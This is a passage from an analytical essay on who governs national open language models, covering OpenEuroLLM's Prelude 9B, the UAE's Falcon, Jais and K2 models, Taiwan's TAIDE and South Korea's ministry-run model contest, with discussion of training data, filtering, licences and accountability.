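Hajič leads the project, and Sampo Pyysalo of the University of Turku is its technical lead. OpenEuroLLM divides its labour into work packages, each led by a partner. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen leads the evaluation package and also works on instruction tuning, a part of post-training. This gives it unusual influence over the model's character, because it helps shape the model's answers and decide how to judge them.

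The outside advisers sit on an Open Strategic Partnership Board. According to Hajič's slides, the board has a "strategic advisory role" and draws on open-source developers, language model experts (some from outside the EU), experienced model builders and legal experts. The slides list no philosophers, social scientists, minority representatives or ordinary users. The board can warn the partners of problems, but the slides describe no power to block a release.

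OpenEuroLLM's public documents describe no votes and no procedure for settling a disagreement about data or alignment. Partners in EU projects usually cover voting and conflicts in a separate agreement with each other, which they rarely publish. If the Norwegian partner wanted to remove anti-gay web pages from the training text and the Italian partner did not, an outsider could not know whether Hajič, Pyysalo or a majority of the twenty partners would decide.

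In practice the partners seem to settle many such matters by experiment. According to Hajič's slides, they will choose the mixture of training data experimentally and release models based on evaluation results. On its page at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, OpenEuroLLM lists trial models whose names suggest that it compared mixtures of 80 to 20 and 60 to 40. Experiments are a good way to find out which mixture produces better Finnish, but they can't settle whether a model should sound more like a Finnish newspaper or an American one unless someone first writes a test for that, and that person would be making the value choice.

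The partners' own languages also get more attention. The project published detailed evaluations of its first model's performance in German, Norwegian and Finnish. Norwegian is not an official EU language, but the University of Oslo is a partner. No partner comes from Bulgaria or Malta.

### Prelude

The consortium's first official model, Prelude 9B, has about 9 billion parameters. *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it came out on 3 December 2026. The first models were due on 31 July. The project had published unfinished versions of Prelude by that month, so it may have formally met the deadline.

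According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the consortium released the model's weights, code, training logs, intermediate versions and most of the data. It was still preparing the data from the last phase of training for release. Prelude will be fully open once that data is out.

Prelude's training text came to about 10 trillion tokens, 80% of them English, mathematics and program code. The other 34 languages shared the remaining 20%, an average of about 0.6% each. English and code made up only 30% of GPT-SW3's training text. OpenEuroLLM says Prelude's data has "a strong European flavour", which is true of the number of languages but not of their share of the text.

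The English training text came largely from collections that American groups had assembled, such as DCLM and NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC. DCLM's makers had kept web pages that resembled either examples written mostly by OpenAI's GPT-4 or popular explanations from a Reddit forum. American judgments about what makes a good web page therefore helped shape the European model's training data. The partners had practical reasons to use these collections. They are large, free and well tested, and building an English equivalent would have used up much of the budget.

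Prelude copies the design of Alibaba's Qwen3 but not its weights, so it inherited no opinions from the Chinese model's training. SEA-LION, by contrast, starts with whatever its base model has already learned.

Prelude continues text rather than answering as an assistant would, and nobody has yet decided how it should answer questions. The consortium says the model has not been instruction-tuned, aligned or safety-filtered and has no refusal behaviour. If someone types "Should two men be able to marry?", Prelude may add more questions, as if writing a survey, or continue with an imaginary forum post arguing for or against. A different opening sentence could easily produce the opposite view.

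During training, the developers quickly checked each intermediate version of the model by having it complete four sentences in 36 languages. One was the opening of a story, for which they used each language's own fairy-tale formula instead of translating "Once upon a time". This is about the most explicit cultural adaptation in the project's published tests.

The consortium promised a post-trained version within a few weeks of the release. It has not said which training examples it will use, but by May 2026 its Hugging Face page offered translations of two datasets called Dolci. According to *CroCo* (2026), a paper on multilingual training, one of them, *Dolci-Instruct-SFT*, is the collection of example answers behind OLMo 3, a fully open American model. It consists mostly of coding, reasoning, chat and mathematics, and the translated version has 5.4 million rows.

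The other dataset, with 3.3 million rows, is for direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. If $A$ is the preferred answer and $B$ the rejected one, training reduces

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}, \qquad m = \ln\frac{p(A)}{p_0(A)} - \ln\frac{p(B)}{p_0(B)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability the model assigned to an answer before this training, $p$ is the probability it assigns now, and $\beta$ again controls how far the model may drift. The quantity shrinks as $A$ becomes more likely relative to $B$. Translating a pair into Polish doesn't change which answer counts as better. If the original pair favours a reply that lays out both sides of the marriage debate, the Polish version also trains the model to lay out both sides, whether or not any Pole would have chosen that reply.

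The project may use other data for Prelude, or add European examples. It has already processed at least five more post-training collections to remove overlaps with its benchmark questions, which could inflate test scores. A similar check for contested political content would be technically possible, though someone would have to decide what to look for.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act sets four basic duties. A developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two if they publish the weights and describe the model's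 architecture and use. The Apertus team, which is outside the EU, also chose to follow these rules.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For Prelude that gives

$$6 \times (9.1 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{13} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23}$$

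which is about an eighteenth of the threshold. Prelude's makers therefore have to respect copyright and summarise their data. They would have to do the same if they had trained it to defend gay marriage, or to condemn it.

The Act also restricts how people use AI. For example, it bans some manipulative systems and requires chatbots to tell users that they are machines. Other laws still apply to the output, including national laws against incitement to hatred. These laws rule out some extreme behaviour, but on most contested questions they let the developer decide whether the model gives a particular answer, refuses or summarises the arguments.

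A larger European model would face more demanding rules. Pala (2026) reported in *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* that in June 2026 the Commission chose another consortium, EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official languages. If that model uses all its parameters for every token, it will cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk after training on about 4 trillion tokens, less than half of what Prelude was trained on. EUROPA's developers would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which under the Act include harm to fundamental rights. They would have to put at least some judgements about values in writing for the Commission's AI Office. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that EUROPA would show Europe could match the best "while staying true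 to our values", but did not specify those values.

### Too many partners and too few principles

Some observers doubted from the start that such a large consortium could compete, AIChief reported. The Commission had required only four applicants from three countries, so the partners chose the size. If they split the budget evenly, each would get less than €1.9 million over three years. Sarlin argued at the launch that bringing Europe's leading AI organisations together would instead concentrate the continent's efforts, according to an unsigned article also titled *OpenEuroLLM*.

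Prelude is some evidence for Sarlin's view. The consortium reports that Prelude ranks among the strongest of the open models tested on multilingual benchmarks, and is broadly competitive with similar fully open models in English. These are the developers' own results, but they published the scores and the code. However, the Swiss had released a 70-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions more than a year earlier. EuroLLM, a separate European project whose developers include the University of Edinburgh and the company Unbabel, described a 22-billion-parameter model with a chat version in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), ten months before Prelude. The delay may be due as much to a lack of computing time as to the number of partners, since the big allocation came only in December 2025.

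The complaint about vague values is harder to answer. The project's best defence, like that of Apertus, is that it builds a foundation for others to adapt. This defence works fairly well for Prelude, which has no settled way of responding to users. It will work less well for the post-trained version, which will have learned from somebody's examples how to respond to questions on subjects such as marriage.

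The Commission could deal with this before the final models are due, because EU grant agreements can be amended. It would be enough to add one deliverable, a public document stating how the models should handle questions on which member states disagree, who approved that approach and how the partners tested for it. The consortium would then have to explain to the Commission why the models behaved differently, if they did.

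## The UAE's Falcon, a model owned by a government research body

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), owns the institute that builds the Falcon models, so its government could order the engineers to make Falcon answer in a particular way. The European Commission, by contrast, can hold OpenEuroLLM's partners only to what they promised in a grant agreement. There is little public evidence that Abu Dhabi has given such an order. The best-documented Falcon models were trained mainly on English web pages. A team drawn largely from a French company filtered those pages using a French university's list of blocked websites.

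The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) trained those models, which have 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, between December 2022 and mid-2023. It has since released several newer model families, including Arabic versions.

### The crown prince and his council

TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which the ruler of Abu Dhabi created in May 2020. Under the law, printed in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2020), ATRC answers to the Executive Council, in effect the emirate's cabinet. The Executive Council approves ATRC's strategy and budget and can change its functions, and the Executive Council's chairman appoints ATRC's board and secretary-general. ATRC must report to the Executive Council on its work and finances every three months. The law doesn't mention TII, but it allows ATRC to set up laboratories and companies.

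In 2020 Mohamed bin Zayed, then crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council, made his son Khaled chairman of ATRC's board. Mohamed is now ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE, and Khaled has succeeded him as crown prince and chairman of the Executive Council. As Executive Council chairman, Khaled reorganised ATRC's board and stayed on as its chairman, according to ATRC's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed issues resolution to restructure Advanced Technology Research*.

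The other board members include Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, and Sultan Al Jaber, whom ATRC's *Executive Board* lists as the federal industry minister and the head of the national oil company. ATRC's secretary-general, Faisal Al Bannai, also advises the president. He was running the state arms group EDGE when he was appointed, according to EDGE's *His Excellency Faisal Al Bannai Appointed as Secretary General* (2020). Najwa Aaraj is TII's chief executive.

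Abu Dhabi's leaders have a great deal of control over Falcon but very little accountability for it. The Executive Council is formally a stronger forum than any in the cases so far. It hears from ATRC four times a year and sets its budget, and the Council's chairman can replace ATRC's board. But Bovens's definition of accountability requires an actor and a forum, and Khaled leads both the board and the Council. If the board had to justify Falcon's answers about the government, he would be explaining himself to a meeting he chairs.

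The law gives outsiders no way to ask questions either. ATRC doesn't have to publish its quarterly reports, and its board chooses the auditors, who check only the accounts. Abu Dhabi has no elected parliament, and the UAE's Federal National Council can only advise. An Emirati could complain about Falcon at a majlis, the traditional audience where rulers hear petitions, but couldn't vote anyone out if the response was unsatisfactory.

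The Falcon Foundation might have widened this circle. TII launched it in February 2024 as a non-profit for open-source AI and, as a founding member, committed $300 million, according to TII's *UAE’s Technology Innovation Institute Launches ‘Falcon Foundation’* (2024). In the full press release, carried by the start-up news site Wamda (2024), TII spoke of bringing others together to "establish transparent governance models". Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?* described the Foundation as an apparent attempt to make Falcon a global standard, as the Linux Foundation had done for Linux. However, many competing companies contribute to Linux, whereas TII was to drive the Falcon Foundation at first. The Foundation's announced job was to fund projects and bring developers together, which gives it no obvious say in how Falcon answers questions.

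### A French blocklist

About 76% of the early models' training text came from RefinedWeb, a collection of English web pages. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) explain how they made it in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. Five of the nine authors listed LightOn, a French AI company, as their affiliation. The paper also describes the dataset as "privately funded" by TII, which is odd because TII is a government institute.

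Penedo and colleagues wanted their filtering to be "neutral". They avoided machine-learning classifiers, because these can remove too much text from minorities. They also chose not to block pages for containing particular words, as GPT-SW3's developers did, because such blocking tends to remove medical and legal pages along with the pornography. Instead, they screened for adult content using only each page's address.

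They started with a list of 4.6 million websites that a university in Toulouse maintains for blocking sites on university networks. These are the main categories they used:

| Category | Websites |
|---|---|
| Adult, "from eroticism to hard pornography" | 4,516,478 |
| Phishing and malware | 42,445 |
| Dating | 3,829 |
| Online casinos | 1,365 |
| Hate and racism | 390 |
| Chat | 244 |
| Gambling sites regulated in France | 69 |

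Adult sites make up about 99% of the list, while hate and racism sites make up less than 0.01%. The list therefore does far more to keep eroticism out of Falcon than racism, although one large racist forum can have more pages than hundreds of small pornographic sites.

Penedo and colleagues tried the list on 832 million pages, and it blocked about 6 million. They then checked by hand every site with more than 4,000 blocked pages and unblocked the harmless ones, such as blogging platforms and pop-culture news. A gay community forum with 3,000 pages in the sample would have stayed blocked if the university had wrongly listed it as "adult".

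They also checked the words in each address against three lists. A page was removed if

$$n_{\text{strict}} \geq 1 \quad\text{or}\quad n_{\text{hard}} \geq 1 \quad\text{or}\quad n_{\text{soft}} \geq 2$$

where each $n$ counts the matches with one list. Strict words count even inside longer words, and hard words only on their own. Soft words, such as "sex" and "escort", are suspicious only in combination. An address containing "same-sex-marriage" has one soft match, so the page stays in. An article about the labour rights of sex workers would be removed if its address contained both "sex" and "escort". Penedo and colleagues chose the words by hand, but they partly relied on pages that a machine-learning toxicity detector had flagged, so a classifier had some influence on the neutral filter after all.

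This method probably removes fewer pages about gay people than the Swedish one, and nothing in it seems to reflect Emirati priorities. The UAE's internet censors, who have their own list of banned subjects, would have blocked different pages. But, as with Apertus, text from the general web has its own slant. Penedo and colleagues found about as much rude or disrespectful text as in The Pile, a widely used American dataset. They acknowledge that this measure doesn't cover social bias.

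The RefinedWeb datasheet answers "No" to whether anyone conducted an ethical review, whether outsiders can contribute to the dataset and whether the filtering software is available. TII released a random sample of 600 billion tokens, or 12% of RefinedWeb. The early Falcon models are therefore open-weight, with an unusually large public sample of the data.

### No Arabic in the training mix

The rest of the training text included books, program code, Reddit discussions and web pages in other European languages, but no Arabic web pages. As Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, explain, they considered only languages with a Latin alphabet and plenty of web text. (Their list includes Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic.)

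Almazrouei and colleagues decided how much text to include in other languages by testing whether it would harm Falcon's English. They trained small models with and without 10% of such text and tested them all on English tasks. The English-only model averaged 53.7, and the two multilingual ones 53.4 and 53.6, which is within the margin of error. They settled on 8%. Because all the tests were in English, the experiment could not detect any benefit to speakers of other languages. This is a strange way for an Arab government's institute to choose languages, and they probably did it because they wanted to compete with American models on American tests.

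The account of the books is also hard to believe. Almazrouei and colleagues attribute 214 billion tokens, 6% of the total, to Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works. The library has about 75,000 books, which would come to roughly 10 billion tokens. Either the figure is wrong or most of the books came from somewhere else. The source matters because a model would learn quite different attitudes to marriage from Victorian novels than from modern ones.

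### Post-training and the Arabic versions

Almazrouei and colleagues left alignment to future work. They released lightly tuned chat versions to show what was possible, and urged anyone who deployed Falcon to add safeguards and test for bias. TII's model card for the 40-billion-parameter chat version names Baize, a set of conversations in which OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote both sides, as the main source of example answers. TII also trained the larger chat version on ChatGPT conversations, from a collection called UltraChat. If asked whether two men should be able to marry, an early Falcon chatbot would therefore probably have answered much as ChatGPT would. Same-sex relations are illegal in the UAE, so the government may well have been distributing a model more liberal than the country's laws.

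TII has since described its training methods in more detail, but mostly for skills that are easy to score. The technical report for its 2026 model Falcon H1R 7B covers training strategies and results on reasoning tests, according to ITWeb's *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning* (2026). TII does not appear to have published a charter for any Falcon model. It also does not seem to have said who writes or approves the example answers on politics and religion, or whether ATRC reviews them.

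TII adopted cultural aims with its Arabic models, the first of which it released in 2025. Al Bannai said that its successor, Falcon-H1 Arabic, supports the "linguistic and cultural needs of the region", according to Computer Weekly's *TII’s Falcon-H1 Arabic sets global standard for Arabic AI*. TII cites the model's first place on a leaderboard for language understanding, reasoning and culture. A model can score well on such tests by correctly answering questions about customs, such as which dish people eat at Eid, regardless of how it answers questions about their governments.

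Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Falcon-H1 Arabic, is the most explicitly national version. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that TII's researchers trained it on authentic Emirati content, texts about Emirati heritage, and machine-generated examples in the local dialect. It scored 84.83% on a test of everyday speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry, the highest score of any open model tested. Al Bannai said having such capabilities in the UAE gives the country the freedom to set its own priorities.

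TII's choice of whom to serve is a value judgement. Only about a tenth of the UAE's residents are citizens, and Indians are the largest national group. Along with Falcon-Emirati, TII launched a speech-recognition model that, according to Al Bayan, handles the languages most used by citizens, residents and international communities. It covers Arabic, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, but not Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam or Bengali, which millions of residents speak at home. TII may have lacked good recordings in those languages, but "Emirati" culture here clearly means the culture of citizens.

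### What TII kept through its licences

TII has alternated between restrictive and open licences. When it released Falcon 40B in May 2023, it wanted commercial users to pay 10% of their revenue above $1 million. Within days it dropped this demand and switched to Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict what people may use the model for. Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable and doesn't specify which country's law governs it. TII therefore gave up nearly all its legal influence over Falcon 40B.

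For Falcon 180B, released that September, TII wrote its own licence, which Almazrouei and colleagues describe as having "restrictions related to responsible use". It requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy that TII keeps on its website and may change, so someone who accepted the rules in 2023 could later break new ones. A company also needs TII's permission to offer the model to others as a hosted service. This requirement has little to do with responsible use, but it lets TII decide which companies can offer the model to the public, since hardly anyone can run a model with 180 billion parameters at home.

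The policy is short and mostly conventional. It bans exploiting children, spreading false information to harm people, and defaming or disparaging others. It has no rules about politics, but it also bans any use that breaks applicable law, and the effect of that ban varies by country. It adds little in Sweden, whereas in the UAE a cybercrime law punishes people who publish material online that damages the state's reputation. An Emirati journalist who used Falcon 180B to draft an article about mistreated construction workers might therefore break the licence as well as the law.

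ITWeb describes Falcon H1R 7B as "open-source" under the Falcon TII License. TII generally presents its recent licences as Apache 2.0 plus an acceptable-use policy. By the usual definition, an open-source licence can't restrict what people use the software for, so "open-weight" would be more accurate. TII can hardly enforce the policy against people who run a small model on their own laptops, but it can much more easily find and sue a large hosting company.

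### Has anyone made Falcon flatter its owners?

No published test with a stated method seems to cover what Falcon says about the UAE's rulers, labour conditions or human rights. This is a large gap because the engineers' employer has an obvious interest in how the model answers.

Falcon's openness would make part of such a test fairly easy. Researchers could, for example, write an opening sentence about the kafala system, which ties a migrant worker's residence permit to an employer. They could then give that sentence to both the pretrained model and the chat model and compare how likely each is to continue with criticism or with praise. If criticism were three times as likely as praise in the pretrained model but only a third as likely in the chat model, post-training would have shifted the odds toward praise by a factor of nine.

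This would show where the change happened but not why. Somebody at TII might have written flattering examples, or the model might have learned ChatGPT's tendency to be polite about everything. To find out, researchers would need the example conversations. TII's public sample of RefinedWeb is random, so they could check the effect of the pretraining text more directly by counting how many of the sample's pages about Emirati labour are critical. RefinedWeb's most common sources include CNN and The New York Times, so the early models must have been trained on a fair amount of criticism.

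The Arabic models are harder to judge, because deliberate tuning is difficult to distinguish from the effects of skewed source text in a country that punishes criticism. People in the UAE rarely publish attacks on their rulers, so authentic Emirati content contains plenty of praise for them and hardly any criticism. A model trained on that content may learn to be deferential because of speech laws the government passed years earlier, even if every engineer involved was fair.

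### Jais and K2

Abu Dhabi has at least two other families of open models, and their developers made quite different choices.

| Family | Main developers | Languages at launch | What they released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | TII | Mostly English | Weights and a sample of the data |
| Jais | Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras | Arabic and English | Weights |
| K2 | MBZUAI and partners | Mostly English | Weights, code and data |

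Jais came out in August 2023. It was developed by Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42; MBZUAI, the emirate's AI university; and Cerebras, an American chip company. They designed Jais around Arabic from the start, whereas TII had trained its first Falcon models without any Arabic web pages. They also published a system prompt for the chat version. Most of it is ordinary safety advice, but it also includes instructions to stay positive, to say nothing bad about anything and not to give legal advice. A model that followed these instructions would give little help to a labourer asking about an employer who had kept his passport.

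The prompt is probably this timid because an engineer was worried about embarrassing screenshots, not because of government influence, since American developers were writing equally timid prompts in 2023. The effect on the labourer is the same either way. But at least the prompt is public, so people can criticise it, and anyone who runs Jais can delete it.

MBZUAI has gone furthest with openness. In 2024 it and its partners released the first K2 model with its training data, code and intermediate versions, which makes it fully open, like Apertus. But the K2 name doesn't always mean a model is fully open, because K2 Think, a reasoning model from 2025, used Alibaba's Qwen as its base. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* that the latest family, K2 Horizon, has six versions, one small enough to run on a watch.

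The UAE alone has produced an English model filtered with a French list, an Arabic model with instructions to be positive, and a fully open model. Their developers disagreed about languages and openness even though the public has no vote on these choices. The choices evidently depended a lot on what each institution wanted. A university gains prestige when other researchers can reproduce its work, while a company such as G42 has products to sell. An authoritarian government can also tolerate a fully open model, at least while it causes no trouble.

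This variety does not extend to the top leadership. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, chairs G42. He also chairs the council responsible for Abu Dhabi's AI policy, with Crown Prince Khaled as his deputy, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Al Mubarak sits on that council and on ATRC's board, and chairs MBZUAI's board of trustees. If these few men decided that all three model families should answer a question about the royal family the same way, no institution in the country could stop them.

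### Openness as foreign policy

TII's researchers give idealistic reasons for releasing their models. Almazrouei and colleagues call language models a foundational technology for civilisation that people should share responsibly. They argue that open research speeds up progress and makes models safer because more people can work on them. Al Bannai puts more weight on national interests. When TII released Falcon H1R, he said wider access to advanced AI supports economic growth, research leadership and "long-term technological resilience".

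A more sceptical reading is that the UAE releases models as a form of diplomacy. It is a small, rich country that wants engineers and foreign governments to see it as a technological power and not just an oil exporter. A free model makes the country better known in universities and companies around the world, and can offer poorer states an alternative to American and Chinese systems. Al Bannai announced the Falcon Foundation to an audience of foreign officials at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, which suggests he wanted to reach governments as well as software developers.

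The UAE also needs US goodwill. Almazrouei and colleagues trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia processors in Amazon's cloud, so both the chips and the cloud service came from American companies. Since 2023, the US government has required licences to export the most advanced chips to the UAE. Publishing research openly is one way for the UAE to look like a trustworthy partner.

The diplomatic motive doesn't make the models less useful, and it may protect users a little. A government that releases weights to improve its reputation has a reason not to fill them with propaganda, because foreign researchers might find it and say so. Bovens counted bad publicity as a consequence, and for Falcon it may be the only one that Abu Dhabi's rulers don't control. But this protection works only when outsiders can examine what people are using. According to Al Bayan, people will get access to Falcon-Emirati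 through TII's chat service, where TII can change the system prompt at any time without outsiders seeing it.

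## Taiwan and South Korea, where ministries commission the models

The governments of Taiwan and South Korea also decide which national models get built, but unlike Abu Dhabi's rulers, they can be voted out. Taiwan's science council wants a model that reflects Taiwanese values and doesn't repeat Beijing's account of the island. South Korea's science ministry has a stated cultural aim, but the rule it has enforced most strictly concerns who trained the model's weights.

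### A Taiwanese chatbot with Beijing's answers

In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a trial chatbot called CKIP-Llama-2-7b online. It adapted Meta's Llama 2 to traditional Chinese characters, which Taiwan uses and mainland China mostly doesn't. According to Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024), users who asked who led their country were told it was Xi Jinping, China's president. Those who asked for the date of National Day were given China's, 1 October, instead of Taiwan's, 10 October. Academia Sinica soon removed the model from its website (Ting and Chung, *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up*, 2023).

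A short quiz would have caught both of those errors, but a third answer is harder to classify. Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* reports that the chatbot, when asked its nationality, said it was Chinese, an identity that most of Taiwan's 23 million people don't share. Some of them do, though, and Taiwan's main parties have argued about it for decades. A developer who trains a model to say "Taiwanese" is therefore making a value choice, even if most users would want it.

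Press reports give two explanations of what went wrong. Radio Free Asia reported that the training data had been converted from Chinese sources. Conversion replaces simplified characters with traditional ones but leaves the content, such as the date 1 October, unchanged. Lee Yuh-jye of Academia Sinica instead blamed Chinese web content that had reached the chatbot through Llama 2, according to the Liberty Times. This can't fully explain the errors, because Meta trained Llama 2 on very little Chinese text. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, reported that the chatbot also told users that a Fudan University group and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had developed it, and that its birthday was 7 February 2023.

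The model more likely learned such a specific biography from example conversations written for a Chinese chatbot than from ordinary web pages. Academia Sinica attributed the answers to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, but most of them would have been correct for a chatbot in Shanghai. If the examples were the source, the values entered during post-training, and using an American base model could not have prevented that.

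Members of the public found all this by asking the model simple questions. Their complaints were enough to get it withdrawn, a greater effect than any official tester in either country has had.

### What Taiwan's science council ordered

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body, announced its own model, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE), in February 2023. That was eight months before the Academia Sinica episode, so the episode can't have caused the project, though it strengthened the case for it. The council wanted TAIDE to counter the bias often found in international models and to take Taiwanese culture and values into account, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In June 2023 the Taipei Times (2023) put the budget at NT$2–3 billion (US$65–98 million).

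The project had little computing power for that task. Lee Yuh-jye, also one of TAIDE's conveners, told reporters in 2024 that Meta had trained Llama 3 on 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors and "we only have 72" (Hsiao, 2024). TAIDE's developers therefore adapted American models, including Meta's Llama, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and, most recently, Google's Gemma 3. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to start its name with "Llama 3", so Taiwan released its national model in April 2024 as Llama 3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1. The licence also applies Meta's acceptable-use policy to adapted versions, so an American company wrote some of the rules for using Taiwan's model.

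Engineers can't train a model on the instruction "take Taiwanese values into account", so the TAIDE team made it a technical requirement by turning it into a list of texts. According to *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, an unofficial copy of the project's chronology, the team negotiated with government units and private publishers for the right to use their text in the first public version. In Taiwan Panorama's *TAIDE* (2026), Chang Chau-lyan points out that developers elsewhere often rely on fair use, a copyright exception, instead. Taiwan News reported that recent versions also include material in the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities. The requirement concerns both language and values, and its motive is partly security. Huang Han-hsuan of Academia Sinica called TAIDE a digital "bulwark" for Taiwan's linguistic, historical and social autonomy.

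The texts that agencies and publishers will license may underrepresent some views, though. In a 2018 referendum, about 72% of Taiwan's voters supported restricting marriage in the Civil Code to a man and a woman. Taiwan has let same-sex couples marry since 2019, and official documents since then describe the law as it stands. A model whose training data on marriage came mostly from ministries would describe the law accurately but might misrepresent how many people disagreed with it.

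The council also controls releases. According to the same chronology, the developers obtained its consent before they published the Llama 3 version. The public records of Apertus, GPT-SW3 and SEA-LION show no approval this explicit, and it makes the council responsible for the versions it approves. What the council checks is less clear. Yang, in *NSTC releases new AI language model*, reported that the council praised the developers for finishing their tests in four days. That is enough time to check basic answers, such as who the president is and when National Day falls, but not to test a few hundred contested questions in several wordings. The project advertised the first version's skill at office work, such as summaries, emails and translation. It does not appear to have published results on political questions, which is surprising for a model meant to resist political bias.

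In December 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a "sovereign AI corpus" with contributions from more than 200 government agencies, including the councils for Hakka affairs and Indigenous peoples (Yang 2025, *The Department of Data Science and Technology has launched the Beta version*). The first release contained about 600 million tokens, less than a tenth the size of the Swiss court decisions that the Apertus team left out. The ministry also wrote a standard licence to encourage agencies to release more. Officials can therefore influence future models without giving orders, by choosing which documents to contribute.

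People had downloaded TAIDE more than 170,000 times by early 2025, according to PDIS's *Taiwan’s version of ChatGPT “TAIDE” downloaded over 170,000 times*. The council seems to have had doubts about the project, but Chuang reported in *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development* that it has since changed its position and formed a task force to lead work on a multimodal foundation model, which handles images or sound as well as text.

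Taiwan's legislature votes on the council's budget and can question its minister, and state auditors can examine the spending. There is no public sign that either has examined TAIDE's answers. Outsiders can test the weights, but no published rule requires the council to respond to what they find.

### South Korea's elimination contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has teams compete to build models instead of commissioning one model from one team. The project began in June 2025 as a first step towards President Lee Jae-myung's campaign pledge to make the country a leading AI power. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), the ministry wanted to end technological, cultural and economic-security dependence on global models. The target it then set had no cultural component. The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions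 own blueprint* (2026) reports that the models should reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best.

Fifteen consortia applied, and in August 2025 the ministry chose five. Their leaders were the cloud arm of the internet company Naver, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, the AI arm of the games company NCSoft. The Korea Times (2025) reported that about 200 billion won (US$136 million) of public money paid for processors and other support. The teams also received data and the right to call themselves a "K-AI company". The ministry planned to eliminate one team every six months until two remained.

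In January 2026 it eliminated two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver's case turned on the rule that a team must design and train its model from scratch. One can write any trained model's weights as

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \text{the changes made in training}$$

The ministry wanted the starting weights, $\theta_{\text{start}}$, to be blank, usually random numbers, and all later changes to be the team's own work. Most of Naver's model met this standard. But Naver took its encoders, the parts that turn images and sound into numbers the language model can use, from existing open models (the image encoder came from Alibaba's Qwen). It also froze them, leaving their weights unchanged. SEA-LION, some versions of which began as Qwen, would have failed this test completely, and so would TAIDE.

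Naver argued that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were only a small part of the system. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that this explanation had come too late to count. His account of the rule was also somewhat unclear. In the transcript published as Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026), he said that external encoders were common and that the problem was using their weights without updating them. That suggests further training might have been enough. But Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports him saying that teams had to clear the weights completely and train again. Ryu promised more detailed guidelines, including scores that depend on how much of the training a team did itself.

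Critics had also linked Upstage's and SK Telecom's models to Chinese ones. Ryu said the experts had faulted these two teams only for how they credited other people's work, and had treated this as an ethical lapse and not a reason to fail them.

What a model says about politics or marriage depends heavily on the example answers it is trained on and very little on a borrowed image encoder. The rule, as Ryu described it, didn't require Koreans to write those answers. A team could start with random weights, train on answers from ChatGPT or Qwen, and still count as independent. Ryu said teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience". As industrial policy, the rule builds the skill to train a model from scratch, which South Korea would need if foreign companies stopped publishing weights, but it doesn't determine whose opinions the model learns.

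### How the ministry scores a national model

After Naver's elimination, the ministry filled the vacancy with Motif Technologies, a smaller company it had turned down in 2025. The four teams went through the second round in August 2026. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) gives the full results.

| Part of the score | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
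|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| State agency's tests | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 start-up chiefs | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

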